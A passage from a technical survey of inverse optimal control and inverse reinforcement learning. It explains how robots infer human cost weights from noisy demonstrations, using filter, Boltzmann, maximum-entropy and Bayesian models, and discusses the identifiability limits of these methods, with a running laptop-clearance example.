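The experiments used two starting points. In one, the robot began with an estimate of (0, 0) and equal uncertainty about both weights. In the other, it began with a nearly correct estimate of the first weight (0.9, with a variance of 0.01) and almost complete uncertainty about the second. Both filters had lower weight error and lower total regret across all the environments than the perceptron. The active filter was especially helpful from the second starting point, where only one weight was left to learn.

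This shows that the filter can improve on the perceptron even when corrections are biased, but the test is narrow. It used one pair of true weights, one kind of mistake and no human participants. Losey and O'Malley also did not tune the perceptron's learning rate for its own performance. At each step they set it to the average diagonal entry of the filter's gain, so both robots learn at about the same overall speed. The comparison is fair in that sense, and it isolates the benefit of adjusting the rate for each feature and environment. A perceptron with a well-chosen rate of its own might have performed closer to the filter, as it does for the hesitant user above.

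The main argument for the filter is that it tracks uncertainty, but the simulation results don't show whether that uncertainty was accurate, because both measures of success concern only the estimate. One could test this directly by counting how often the true weights lay within, say, two standard deviations of the mean.

### Accurate fits and fast ones

The filter takes one local step per demonstration. When the demonstrations have already been collected, a robot can instead search for the weights that best fit all of them. In the standard *bilevel* approach, an outer loop proposes weights, an inner loop solves the forward problem for them, and the outer loop compares the solution with the demonstrations and revises the weights.

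*Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* proves that least squares on optimal solutions is *consistent*, meaning that the estimate converges to the true weights as data accumulate. The proof requires some regularity conditions and three further assumptions:

- The noise has mean zero and is independent of the situation.
- The optimal solution is almost always unique.
- Any wrong set of weights would predict a different solution in some situations that actually occur.

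The same work proves that computing this estimate is NP-hard in general, even when the forward problem is convex and therefore easy, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. The misfit can have many local minima as a function of the weights, and a search that only moves to lower values may stop at one that is not the global minimum. One remedy is to try every point on a grid of weights. At a spacing of 0.01, this requires solving 101 forward problems for a single weight between 0 and 1, but about ten billion for five free weights. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* recommends the method for at most four or five weights.

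A faster method skips the forward problem. It substitutes the demonstrations into the equations that an optimal trajectory satisfies, the *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions*, and chooses the weights for which the demonstrations violate them least. In the laptop example, these conditions require only that the slope of the cost be zero. Finding the weights is usually a convex problem, so a computer can solve it quickly without getting stuck at a local minimum that isn't the best solution.

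As before, noise can make this estimate converge to the wrong weights. At the cluttered table, where a person with w = 0.75 wants a clearance of 1.2, the slope of the cost is 4d − w(2d + 4). Suppose the person is very unsteady and passes at 0.7 half the time and 1.7 the other half. Fitting the best clearance to these by least squares gives w = 0.75. Minimizing the squared slope gives 0.780, and more demonstrations of the same kind leave it at 0.780. If the scatter is only 0.2 either side of 1.2, the estimate is 0.755, so the bias matters little for a steady demonstrator in this example.

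*Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* proves that two established methods of this type are inconsistent. It attributes the inconsistency to measuring errors by their effect on the cost and constraints, when the noise acts on the decision itself. The difference is greatest in problems with constraints.

Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, keep the least-squares criterion but avoid the nested loops by searching for the weights and a trajectory at the same time. The trajectory must satisfy the optimality conditions exactly and be as close as possible to the demonstration, so the noise affects only the distance to the data, not the optimality conditions.

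They tested this on a simulated arm with two joints that reaches for a point in front of the body. The cost was a weighted sum of five terms, such as joint torque and hand speed. They added Gaussian noise to each joint's path, at 11 levels from 0.1 to 10 degrees. The method took 0.549 seconds on average, about 15 times faster than a bilevel search, which took 8.240 seconds. It recovered the weights well at most noise levels. By contrast, Bečanović and colleagues cite earlier work in which the method that minimizes violations made large errors with noise of only 0.1 degrees.

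At some noise levels, the recovered weights were wrong even though the recovered trajectory was close to the true one. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to cost terms that nearly duplicate each other, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. The demonstration contained very little Fisher information about how to divide the weight between such terms. The researchers fitted only one demonstration at a time, so more data might help.

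They call their results preliminary, since they used no human data and no limits on the joints or torques. The optimality conditions hold at every minimum, but they can also hold at other points, including maxima, so the method could in principle return a trajectory that nobody would choose. This didn't happen in their simulations.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues make the search easy by changing the loss function. They add a small penalty to the forward problem, which makes its solution unique and lets it vary smoothly with the weights. The new loss, called a *Fenchel-Young loss*, measures how far the observed decision falls short of the optimum in this modified problem. It is convex when the cost is linear in the weights. Its gradient is the difference between the predicted and observed decisions, multiplied by a known matrix. When the entries of the decision are themselves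 the features, a gradient step is a perceptron update that uses the modified problem's prediction.

In one simulated problem, the error in the new method's weights fell from 1.30 with 50 observations to 0.38 with 1,000. The error rose from 4.25 to 4.96 for a method that minimizes violations of the optimality conditions, which illustrates that method's inconsistency. In another problem, the new method made perfect decisions even though its error in the weights was still 2.19 after 1,000 observations, because only the sign of each weight affected the best decision.

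Li and colleagues also tested the method on travel times in downtown Los Angeles. With two years of data, it took 11 seconds, while the four alternatives took between 256 and 1,218. Its regret was 0.84 per cent, against 3 to 30 per cent for the others. However, the "observed" routes were shortest paths that the researchers computed from recorded travel times, so the test provides little evidence about the mistakes people make when they choose a route. The method's error bounds assume that, for each situation, some allowed weights make the modified optimum equal to the average observed decision. Li and colleagues admit that this assumption could be strong.

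Ahmadi and colleagues' pooled inverse optimization is faster still, but it works only for repeated observations of one decision. The expected error in the fitted decision is at most 2σ/√K after K observations, where σ² is the expected squared length of the noise. With 50 variables and 10,000 observations, a typical run took 8 milliseconds. The standard formulation, which fits a separate optimum to each observation, reached the ten-minute time limit with 100 observations.

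The method recovers the decision but not the weights that led to it. In the linear problems that Ahmadi and colleagues studied, the best decision is a corner of the set of possible decisions, and a range of weights leads to the same corner. They report that range. When they compared the direction of the single set of weights returned by the solver with the true direction, the median cosine was only 0.07 to 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. More observations didn't improve it. Recovering only the decision would be good enough for a robot that will only ever pass the same laptop on the same table, but it might not be for the cluttered table.

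Dahmani and colleagues make the outer loop of the bilevel search more efficient. Bilevel methods often treat the forward problem as a black box, so they have to solve it many times to find which direction to move the weights. The formula for how the optimal trajectory changes with the weights, which supplied H above, gives that direction without these repeated solves. Geometrically, the optimal trajectories for all possible weights form a smooth surface, and the method moves along this surface towards the point nearest the demonstration.

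Dahmani and colleagues applied the method to five recorded arm movements by one person. It took 26.7 seconds on average, against 100.2 for the ordinary bilevel search. On most movements the two methods had similar average errors in the joint angles, 4.2 and 4.4 degrees. Both fitted one movement poorly, with errors of 8.7 and 19.9 degrees, and Dahmani and colleagues suspect that the list of cost terms was incomplete. On another movement, the two methods returned quite different weights, which they take as a sign of several local minima. A faster search does not remove that difficulty, and five movements by one person are too few to show how common it is.

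The method returns a single best fit with no measure of uncertainty, although the sensitivities it already computes are most of what such a measure would need. The sensitivities and an estimate of the noise would together give the Fisher information. Dahmani and colleagues suggest using the same sensitivities to find cost terms that duplicate one another.

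## The Boltzmann demonstrator and how it differs

The Gaussian feature model starts from one optimal trajectory and adds noise to its features. The *Boltzmann model* instead assigns a probability to every trajectory that is possible in the environment:

P(x | θ) = exp(−β θ · φ(x)) / Z(θ).

The *normalising sum* Z(θ) is the sum of exp(−β θ · φ) over all possible trajectories, or the integral if they vary continuously. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favours low-cost trajectories. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always takes the lowest-cost one.

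For someone with w = 0.75, a clearance of 1.5 costs 0.75 and a clearance of 1 costs 1. If β = 2, the first is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely as the second. This model gives impossible observations such as (2.0, 0.3) probability zero, so it never predicts demonstrations that cost less than the optimum.

### Maximum entropy with matched features

The exponential form follows from feature matching and one further principle. Abbeel and Ng's method requires a distribution over trajectories with the same average features as the demonstrations. Many distributions meet this requirement. For example, if the demonstrated clearances are 1.4 and 1.6, any distribution with mean 1.5 and variance 0.01 has the same feature averages, 2.26 and 0.26.

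Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the candidate with the highest *entropy*, −Σ P(x) log P(x), which measures how spread out a distribution is. Any other choice would favour some trajectories for reasons that the feature averages don't supply. The derivation is short:

1. Maximize the entropy subject to two constraints: the average features must equal the observed ones, and the probabilities must add up to one.
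2. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, λ for the features and μ for the total.
3. Set the derivative with respect to each P(x) to zero, which gives −log P(x) − 1 − λ · φ(x) − μ = 0.
4. Solve for P(x). The result is proportional to exp(−λ · φ(x)), which is the Boltzmann model with λ = βθ.

For the two clearances, the answer is a Gaussian with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Its multipliers are 12.5 for the detour and 37.5 for closeness. Only the product of β and θ appears in the model, but the two weights add up to one here, so we can recover β = 50 and w = 0.75 separately.

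This argument justifies a choice of distribution for an observer who knows only the average features. It gives no reason to think that people actually choose this way.

The same model makes fitting simple. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights is

β (E[φ] − φ(x)),

where E[φ] is the list of average features under the current weights. If the person keeps closeness lower than the model predicts, the weight on closeness goes up. At the best fit the predicted and observed averages are equal, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds. When actions have predictable results, the log-likelihood has no misleading local maxima. At the laptop, the slope with respect to w is 4β(d − 2w), so the estimate is half the average clearance. The clearances 1.4 and 1.6 give exactly 0.75, where least squares on the features gave 0.751.

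Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and described the routes using 22 features, such as road type and turns. They fitted the model to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403. On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 per cent for the fastest route and 77.3 per cent for a model that applies the exponential rule to each action separately. The improvement over this second model is small. Nobody knew the drivers' true weights, so the test could only measure how well the fitted weights predict routes.

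### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The action model comes from Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume the person chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the total reward from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α corresponds to β. They also assume the person's policy stays the same over time, so the likelihood of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of the observed actions.

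The trajectory model and the action model can give the same route different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a first turning before they split. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model gives each first turning a probability of one half, so the two routes that share a turning get one quarter each and the third route gets one half. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a flaw in the action model, since plans with equal rewards should be equally likely.

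Ramachandran and Amir suggest three priors over reward functions: a uniform distribution for an observer who knows nothing, one concentrated near zero if most states probably don't matter, and one with peaks at both extremes for tasks with a few goal states.

In the laptop example, the earlier prior for w has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. With β = 2, each demonstration adds 8β = 16 to the precision. After one clearance of 1.5, the precision rises from 25 to 41, the mean moves to 0.598 and the standard deviation falls to 0.156. With β = 50, the same demonstration would move the mean to 0.735. Like the overall size of N, β controls how much the robot learns from one demonstration.

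Larger problems need sampling. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, *PolicyWalk*, takes a random walk through reward functions:

1. Propose a small change to the current reward function.
2. Check whether the current optimal policy is still optimal. If it isn't, update it, starting from the old one.
3. Accept the change with a probability that depends on the ratio of the new posterior density to the old.

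In the long run, the walk visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir tested it on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect simulated agent, one that had not finished learning its task and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The posterior mean was closer to the true rewards than the estimate from Ng and Russell's algorithm. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler that needs much less computation per step than PolicyWalk, scales better and also works in continuous spaces.

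### The difficulty of the normalising sum

The posterior contains two normalising constants. One makes the posterior add up to one over all reward functions, and PolicyWalk never has to compute it because it cancels in the algorithm's ratio. The other, Z(θ), changes with the weights, so it does not cancel.

The laptop example shows what happens without dividing by Z. For a clearance of 1.5, the cost is 2.25 − 2w, which is lowest at w = 1, so an observer who maximized exp(−βC) alone would conclude that w = 1. The same happens for every clearance above 1. Dividing by Z corrects this by comparing the demonstration's cost with the costs of the alternatives under the same weights.

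Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior includes the sums over actions in the constant that cancels, although those sums depend on the reward function. As written, the formula favours rewards that are high everywhere. Keeping the sums in the formula fixes this and adds little computation when each state has only a few actions.

Summing over whole trajectories is harder, because ten options at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by using *dynamic programming*. Their algorithm works backwards from the destination, storing at each state the sum over all the ways to continue, then works forwards to compute the expected number of visits to each state. This handled a network of more than 300,000 road segments, but an arm with seven joints, each with ten possible positions and ten speeds, has 10¹⁴ states, which is too many to store a sum for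 each.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, call Z the main computational challenge in this approach. They estimate it from sampled trajectories, weighting each to correct for how likely the sampling method was to produce it. They show that leaving these weights out, as some earlier methods did, makes the likelihood estimate inconsistent. Their method keeps improving the sampling so that more trajectories have low cost under the current cost estimate.

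### A Gaussian around a local optimum

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, replace the integral with one that has an exact solution. Their *Laplace approximation* describes the cost near the demonstration by its slope g and its matrix of second derivatives A, and ignores everything further away. The exponential of a quadratic cost is a Gaussian, so the log-likelihood becomes

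−(β/2) gᵀA⁻¹g + ½ log |A| + a constant.

The first term penalises weights under which a small change to the demonstration would have greatly lowered its cost. The second favours weights that make the cost rise steeply on either side of the demonstration, so the best weights place the demonstration near a sharp minimum of the cost.

At the laptop, g = 2d − 4w and A = 2, so the approximation is −β(d − 2w)² plus a constant. It is exact here because the cost is quadratic in d. At the cluttered table, A = 4 − 2w, so the curvature depends on the weight. The earlier method of minimizing the squared slope did not account for this and was biased. If the person follows the Boltzmann model, dividing by the curvature and adding the logarithm term removes the bias.

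The approximation also lets Levine and Koltun's method learn from demonstrations that are only locally optimal, such as those of a driver who takes every corner well but chooses a poor route. In simulated navigation with locally optimal examples, the method converged to the correct behaviour, whereas a version of the maximum entropy method that divided the space into a grid did not. On a simulated arm, the grid method became impractical beyond two links, while Levine and Koltun's method continued to work with more.

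They also learned rewards for three driving styles from people driving in a simulator. For the aggressive style, the average speed was 158.1 km/h under the learned reward and 158.2 km/h in held-out demonstrations. The match was worse for the tailgating style, which averaged 97.5 km/h under the learned reward and 115.3 km/h in the demonstrations.

Because the method compares a demonstration only with nearby trajectories, the driver's choice of route provides no evidence about the weights, even if that route was the best one. The method also requires features that vary smoothly, and fitting can fail at the start if the initial weights put a demonstration on a hump in the cost rather than in a valley. Levine and Koltun avoid this failure by adding an artificial feature and gradually removing it.

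### A recent method that uses few trajectories

Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, approximate Z with the demonstration and a handful of other trajectories, which they get by solving the forward problem:

1. Start with small weights and compute the best trajectory for them.
2. Find a change in the weights that makes the demonstration more probable relative to the computed trajectories. Those with lower cost under the current weights count for more.
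3. Solve the forward problem with the new weights. Accept the change if the resulting trajectory is closer to the demonstration in features or in cost, and otherwise try a smaller change.
4. Add the new trajectory to the set and repeat from step 2.

Early trajectories are often bad in informative ways, such as going straight through an obstacle. Random variations on a good demonstration might never do that.

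Mehrdad and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-joint arm with four obstacles and 37 cost features. It needed 14 trajectories and 22 seconds, while the better of two older methods needed 55 trajectories and 51 seconds. The other older method used 20 trajectories and failed to reach the target. Under the true weights, the new method's trajectory had a cost 13.5 per cent above the optimum, compared with 17.6 per cent for the better older method.

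When Mehrdad and colleagues moved the obstacles and the target, the new method's trajectory had twice the cost of the "optimal" one. They point out that the "optimal" trajectory hit the obstacles and theirs didn't, so even the true weights worked poorly in this environment.

The demonstrations in these tests were exact optima computed from known weights, so the results don't show how well the method works with human error. In the arm test, the method kept only the latest computed trajectory, so the likelihood compared just two trajectories. That can be enough to find good weights, but it estimates Z too crudely to give a trustworthy posterior.

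### The two models at the laptop

Losey and O'Malley describe their Gaussian feature model as analogous to earlier models of noisily optimal people. In the laptop example, the cost is (d − 2w)² plus a term without d, which cancels when we divide by Z. The clearance d is therefore also Gaussian under the Boltzmann model, with mean 2w and variance 1/(2β). With w = 0.75 and β = 2, clearances have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 12 per cent are above 2.1, a clearance that isn't optimal for any allowed w.

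The features are not Gaussian, and their means are not the optimal values. As with the hand slips earlier, the variance of the clearance raises both means, here by 1/(2β):

- The mean detour is 4w² + 1/(2β), which is 2.5 where the optimum is 2.25.
- The mean closeness is 4(1 − w)² + 1/(2β), which is 0.5 where the optimum is 0.25.

The Gaussian feature model assumes that errors average to zero, so it treats (2.5, 0.5) as the features of an optimal trajectory. With equal and independent error variances, a fit to unlimited demonstrations minimizes

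(2.5 − 4w²)² + (0.5 − 4(1 − w)²)²,

and settles at about w = 0.777. The extra detour looks like a wish to pass further out and the extra closeness like a wish to pass nearer. The detour wins because it responds more strongly to w. More data would only make the robot more certain of the wrong answer.

The direction of the bias depends on N. With the earlier standard deviations of 0.3 for the detour and 0.1 for closeness, the fit gives 0.70. If N equals the true covariance of the features, including their correlation, the misfit is smallest at exactly 0.75. But it is then less than 0.2 per cent higher at 0.7 or 0.8, so a precise estimate would need a great many demonstrations.

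The error hardly matters at this table. A robot that uses w = 0.777 passes at about 1.55 and has a regret of 0.003, compared with an average of 0.25 for the person's own demonstrations. The models give nearly the same results for a steadier person. With β = 50, the feature means rise by only 0.01, and the features have almost the same covariance as in the earlier analysis of small hand slips.

The models also make different predictions about a new environment. At the cluttered table, where moving away from the best clearance adds more cost, the Boltzmann model with β = 2 predicts that the standard deviation of the clearance falls from 0.5 to 0.45. A Gaussian feature model with a fixed N doesn't link the size of an error to its cost. Repeated demonstrations at both tables could test these predictions.

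| Where the noise is | What the person does | What an observer can estimate | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Aims for the optimum; the feature values miss it by Gaussian errors | The weights, and N from repeated demonstrations | Large slips change the average features |
| Actions | Chooses trajectories or actions with probabilities that fall as cost rises | The weights multiplied by β | Errors don't depend on cost, or many options are nearly the same |
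| Perceived cost | Adds a random shock to each option's cost, then picks the lowest exactly | The weights relative to the size of the shocks | Similar options share the same shock |
| Sensor | Acts optimally; the instrument misreads the trajectory | The weights, and the instrument's error from a known path | The person really does deviate |

It may be impossible to tell from behaviour which row is correct. Kang proves that if the shocks to perceived cost are independent and follow a *Gumbel distribution*, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those of a Boltzmann model that chooses action by action, so no amount of choice data could distinguish the two models. Their interpretations still differ, because a clearance of 1.2 was a mistake in one and what the person wanted at that moment in the other.

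Other kinds of noise can also distort the inferred weights. *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) models drivers as acting on their own estimates of the traffic, but assumes those estimates are correct when learning the drivers' costs. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) warns that a flexible reward function can absorb observation errors.

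### Similar options

The Boltzmann model has trouble with options that are nearly the same. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, give the example of two equally good ways round an obstacle, one on each side. The model gives each a probability of 0.5. If we add two more trajectories on the right that barely differ from the first, the model gives each of the four a probability of 0.25, so the chance of going left falls by half even though neither the left-hand path nor the person has changed.

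The problem is hard to avoid with robot arms, where every trajectory has a continuum of near-copies and some trajectories have more than others. It affects inference as well as prediction. A demonstration with many good near-copies gets a low probability even under the right weights, so the robot learns too little from it, while a demonstration with few near-copies has too much influence.

Bobu and colleagues propose a modified model, LESS, which divides each trajectory's exponential term by its total similarity to all trajectories. The three trajectories on the right then count as one, and the probability of going left returns to 0.5. If two of the three routes from A to B were nearly identical, LESS would also make the lone route about as likely as those two combined. The 50 per cent that Ziebart and colleagues consider a fault may therefore be the better prediction when the two routes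 differ by one side street, but the worse one when they have little in common.

Bobu and colleagues tested the Boltzmann model and LESS on 77 people online. In the group that saw one path on each side, 47.5 per cent chose the left path. In the group that saw one path on the left and three on the right, 41 per cent chose the left. For this second group, the Boltzmann model predicted 23 per cent and LESS predicted 47.5. This is good evidence against the Boltzmann prediction in this task, but only 37 people saw the extra paths, and choosing between drawings is much simpler than guiding a robot arm.

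In simulations, each model inferred the weights better when it had also generated the demonstrations, so LESS helps only to the extent that people behave as it predicts. LESS also needs a measure of similarity between paths, and two paths that have the same features in the robot's model may seem quite different to the person. Transport researchers have long dealt with routes that share roads, and their corrections include *path-size* terms, which adjust for overlap, and *nested* models, which group related routes.

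Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a real robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. They estimated the normalising integral from different random sets of trajectories and compared the resulting posteriors. For single demonstrations in the laptop task, LESS produced more consistent posteriors than the Boltzmann model with sets of up to 100 trajectories, and the difference disappeared at 300. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They suggest that this is because a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominate its posterior whichever trajectories they sample, which would make it stable but not necessarily right. Nobody knew the participants' true weights, so the experiment could not show which model was more accurate.

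## What perfect data would still leave undetermined

Weights are *identifiable* if unlimited demonstrations would determine them uniquely, assuming the robot's model of the person is exactly right. In the laptop example, w is identifiable under both models. The average clearance converges to 2w in the Boltzmann model, and the average features converge to 4w² and 4(1 − w)² in the Gaussian feature model, a pair that is different for every w.

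Perfect data would determine the weights in the example only because the weights add up to one, the robot can choose any clearance, the two features don't rise and fall together, and the whole trajectory is a single choice. Few real problems meet all four conditions, and dropping any of them creates an ambiguity that more data cannot remove.

### Zero weights and overall scale

If both weights are zero, every trajectory has zero cost and is therefore optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere is always a possible solution, whatever the person did. According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell addressed this by selecting the reward under which the expert beats every alternative policy by a margin. This rule is a way to choose between answers, not evidence that the person has the chosen weights.

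A noise model can rule out zero weights. In the Boltzmann model, zero weights make all trajectories equally likely, so clearances that cluster around 1.5 rule them out. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers often cite the constant reward, which zero weights produce, as if it made every version of the problem hopeless, even though it cannot explain all behaviour in models like this one. The Gaussian feature model makes no prediction under zero weights, because it adds noise to a single optimal trajectory and zero weights make every trajectory optimal.

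Without the rule that the weights add up to one, no data can determine their overall scale under the Gaussian feature model. The best clearance is then 2θ₂/(θ₁ + θ₂), which is 1.5 for both (0.25, 0.75) and (25, 75). The model uses the weights only to find the optimal trajectory, so both pairs have the same likelihood for any data.

In the Boltzmann model, the scale of the weights does affect behaviour. With β = 2, the weights (0.25, 0.75) give clearances a standard deviation of 0.5, and weights 100 times larger, (25, 75), reduce it to 0.05. But dividing β by 100 as well, to 0.02, brings it back to 0.5. Behaviour depends only on the product of β and the weights θ, so the data cannot distinguish strong preferences carried out carelessly from mild ones carried out carefully. This is one case of a wider difficulty in telling preferences from mistakes.

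A robot can ignore scale if it only needs the best trajectory for one set of weights, but not if it averages costs over several candidate weights. Tran and colleagues note that adding a constant to the cost of every step is harmless only if something fixes the number of steps. An extra cost of 1 per step adds 20 to every trip if all trips take 20 steps, but it favours shorter trips if their lengths differ.

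### Two routes and a flat likelihood

Now suppose furniture blocks every clearance except 0 and 2. The robot can pass directly over the laptop, with features (0, 4), or take the wide route, with features (4, 0). The costs are 4w and 4(1 − w) respectively, so everyone with w above 0.5 prefers the wide route.

In the Gaussian feature model, the predicted features are (4, 0) for all of these people. A small change in w doesn't change them, so H and the Fisher information are both zero. If the error in each feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, a single observation of (4, 0) makes any w above 0.5 about e⁶⁴ times as probable as any w below it. More demonstrations would not narrow w any further, because the likelihood is flat between 0.5 and 1.

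Within the flat region, the posterior keeps the shape of the prior. If the prior is uniform, the posterior mean is 0.75, whether the person's true w is 0.51, 0.75 or 0.99.

The Boltzmann model gives the wide route a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−β(8w − 4))).

With β = 2, this is 98 per cent for w = 0.75 and 83 per cent for w = 0.6. If the robot knows β, it can therefore work out w from the proportion of trips that go over the laptop. If it doesn't, w = 0.625 with β = 4 fits just as well as w = 0.75 with β = 2. This ambiguity did not arise when the person could choose any clearance, because the robot could then infer w from the average clearance and β from the spread.

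A noisy demonstrator can thus reveal more than a perfect one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this by showing that a Boltzmann policy is compatible with fewer reward functions than an optimal policy. The extra information comes entirely from the assumption that worse mistakes are rarer. If the person took the wrong route on 2 per cent of trips regardless of how much worse it was, the mistakes would carry no information about w.

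Other environments can narrow the interval without relying on mistakes. Suppose the wide route at a second table has a detour of 12, so only people with w above 0.75 would take it. Someone with w = 0.7 takes the wide route at the first table and goes over the laptop at the second, which places w between 0.5 and 0.75. A well-chosen third table could halve the interval again.

### Features that vary together

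Suppose the person may also mind how long the coffee takes to arrive, and that each unit of detour takes two seconds. The third feature is then φ₃ = 2φ₁, and the cost is

(θ₁ + 2θ₃)d² + θ₂(2 − d)².

The weights θ₁ and θ₃ affect behavior only through the sum θ₁ + 2θ₃. A person with weights (0.25, 0.75, 0) minds distance, and a person with (0.05, 0.75, 0.1) mostly minds time, yet both want a clearance of 1.5. Demonstrations can't distinguish these two people under either demonstrator model, because every trajectory has the same cost for both.

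The difference matters if the robot later carries a very full cup at a third of the speed, so that each unit of detour takes six seconds. The first person still wants a clearance of 1.5, but the second now wants 1.07. A robot that gives the second person 1.5 has a regret of 0.26.

In the Boltzmann model, the ratio between the probabilities of two trajectories depends only on the difference between their costs. For a fixed β, two sets of weights therefore predict the same behaviour exactly when switching from one to the other adds the same amount to the cost of every possible trajectory. This can happen with the two routes past the laptop, even though their features are not proportional. Adding 1 to both weights adds 4 to the cost of each route, so we cannot infer both weights from choices between them.

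### Potential shaping

Many methods infer a separate cost for each state and action, which lets them move cost from one step of a trajectory to another without changing the total. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, analysed this under the name *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. If an action a leads from state s to state s′ at a cost of c, replace the cost with

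c′(s, a, s′) = c(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The optimal policy stays the same, for the following reasons:

1. The total cost of a trajectory is the sum of γᵗ times the cost of step t, so shaping adds the sum of γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)].
2. Each state after the start appears twice in this sum, once as the end of a step and once as the beginning of the next. The two terms have opposite signs and cancel.
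3. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. (A trip that ends also needs Φ to be zero at its final state. An endless one needs γ below 1 and a bounded Φ.)
4. No action can change the starting state, so the expected cost of every policy changes by the same amount, and the cheapest policy is still the cheapest.

Boltzmann probabilities don't change either, because a constant added to every cost cancels when we divide by Z. Kang gives a similar proof for people who choose action by action, where shaping shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount.

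Suppose a robot in the kitchen can reach the desk by either of two doors. The left door costs 2 and leads to a hall, from which the last stretch costs 1. The right door costs 1 and leads to a lounge, from which the last stretch costs 3. The left route therefore costs 3 in total, and the right route costs 4. If Φ is 5 in the hall and zero elsewhere, and γ = 1, the left door now costs 7 and the stretch from the hall costs −4, so the left route still costs 3. The shaped costs describe someone who hates entering the hall and loves leaving it, but who behaves exactly like someone with the original costs.

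Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless one assumes more about the problem, any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them by a positive number, can alter the optimal policy in some environment. This is consistent with the two-route example, where many values of w give the same choice at one table but not at every table.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

An ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same behaviour wherever the robot will use them. Skalse and colleagues formalise this test by treating both the data and the intended use as functions of the reward. The data are good enough if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result in the intended use.

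By this test, unlimited demonstrations from a Boltzmann or optimal person are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves a related result for Boltzmann choices: any reward that explains the behaviour gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. ("Dynamics" means the rule that determines which state follows each action.)

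Changing the environment can make the same ambiguity harmful. Suppose a builder removes the hall, so the left door opens directly onto the desk. The true costs are now 2 on the left and 4 on the right. A robot that had learned the shaped costs would have recorded 7 for the left door and would go right, with a regret of 2.

This is consistent with the proof above, which works for any dynamics but requires the robot to recalculate Φ(s′) for the door's new destination. Doing so would bring the cost back to 2. A robot that stores only one number per door can't do this, because the stored 7 doesn't separate out the 5 that belonged to the hall.

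If costs can also depend on where an action leads, the data determine even less. The left door had never led to the desk before, so the learned cost of that event could be anything. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the dynamics have changed, one can choose any expected values and find a reward that produces them while fitting the old data perfectly. A method that prefers simple rewards may still do well, but its success depends on that preference being right, because the data alone do not rule out the other rewards.

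The inferred costs may also be used to understand the person. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that imitation does not fundamentally require the inferred preferences to be the demonstrator's real ones, but studying someone's motives does. A psychologist who took the shaped costs literally would wrongly conclude that the person dislikes halls.

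### Evidence from more than one environment

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out exactly how much remains unknown. They assume a person who maximizes total reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of their choices. Such a person follows a Boltzmann rule at each step, with λ in the role of 1/β. Let π(a | s) be the probability of action a in state s, and let v(s) be the total that the person expects from s onwards. The reward is then

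f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

This is the Boltzmann rule rearranged. Unlimited data determine π, but they are compatible with any function v, and each choice of v gives a different reward. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the probabilities in each state add up to one, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, one too few for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to very general state and action spaces, where rewards can also differ in situations that never occur.

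Cao and colleagues then suppose the observer watches two people who have the same reward but different discount factors or environments with different dynamics. Each person's behaviour gives a formula for f, with its own unknown v. The two formulas must agree for every state and action, which gives nk equations for 2n unknowns. If the two situations differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. The exact condition, which Cao and colleagues call *value-distinguishing*, is that the two shaping terms can match in every state and action only if at least one of the two functions in those terms is constant.

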